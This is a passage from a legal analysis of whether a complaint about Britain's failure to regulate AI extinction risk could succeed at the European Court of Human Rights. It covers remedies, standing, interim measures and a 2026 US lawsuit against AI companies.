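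The gap in the Act might allow a complaint about missing legislation to reach Strasbourg sooner. In *Burden v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the Court did not require two sisters to seek a declaration that a tax law was incompatible with the Convention, because such a declaration would not have obliged anyone to change it. The Londoner could argue that if British courts cannot order ministers to legislate, there is no effective remedy to try. Bringing at least one case in Britain first would be safer, since the Court rejects complaints when it finds that applicants overlooked a remedy.

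*Human Rights Climate Cases*, by the law firm Hausfeld, points out a further problem for associations. Only victims can sue under the Human Rights Act, whereas the Swiss association had standing without itself being a victim of the harm. British judges might interpret the Act more broadly to fit the Swiss judgment, but that is uncertain.

### What a judgment could order

If the Londoner won, the European Court of Human Rights would declare that Britain had violated the Convention and could award compensation and costs. Britain would then have to end the violation, but would choose how to do so under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers. In the Swiss case, the Court awarded €80,000 for costs and said the issues were too complex for it to prescribe any measures. It was much more prescriptive with Italy in *Cannavacciuolo*.

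The Court cannot strike down a British statute, write a new one or give orders to an AI company. It can tell a state to take interim measures while a complaint is pending if there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm, and it mostly does this to stop deportations. A request to block the release of a model would be a bold extension, but it might be arguable if the government's own testers had reported that the model had a specific and deadly ability.

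Without such an order, the process is slow compared with AI development. Mr Müllner applied to the Court in 2021 and was still waiting in 2026, despite his priority status. A complaint about a particular AI model would probably end long after the company had replaced that model. A complaint should therefore be about the missing rules, which would apply to later models too.

The closest reported case to such a claim in late 2026 seems to be one against companies. On 12 November, four American organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) lists its co-plaintiffs as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want to halt further AI development, according to Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their suit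 relies on California's law against unfair business practices, not on the right to life. If it succeeded, an American judge could give the companies a direct order, which no human rights court could do. The plaintiffs would not have to prove that any government had failed in its duty, but to have standing under Californian law, private plaintiffs must generally have lost money or property.

### Complaining before the catastrophe

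If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to complain, so any claim about extinction has to come beforehand and rest on exposure to the risk.

This conflicts with how the European Court normally works. In the Swiss judgment it called its function "by definition reactive rather than proactive" and said that in theory it can examine a violation only after it has happened. The rule is tolerable for most dangers, because relatives or survivors can hold the state to account later, but it would mean that no court ever examined the worst possible breach of the right to life, one that led to human extinction.

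The Londoner could answer that Britain is already violating the right to life by failing to regulate a dangerous activity, even if the deaths that could result have not happened. The Human Rights Committee accepts the principle, since General Comment 36 does not require anyone to have died. The European Court accepts it in part. It allowed residents who escaped the Vladivostok flood to rely on the right to life, but they had been in the path of the water.

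*Soering v. the United Kingdom* (1989) is also a precedent for ruling before irreparable harm occurs. Britain planned to extradite a young German to Virginia, where he might have spent years on death row. The Court ruled before he left because the suffering he risked was serious and irreparable. Extinction would also be irreparable, but Soering faced a specific decision about himself, based on a known charge and known prison conditions. The Londoner would be complaining about an uncertain danger to everybody.

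Most of these difficulties would disappear after a smaller disaster. The European Court of Human Rights said that its strict climate test does not affect people who complain of a specific loss they have already suffered. If a British AI model caused a thousand deaths in London, bereaved families would count as victims under the ordinary rules and would not have to show that they had been in more danger than their neighbours.
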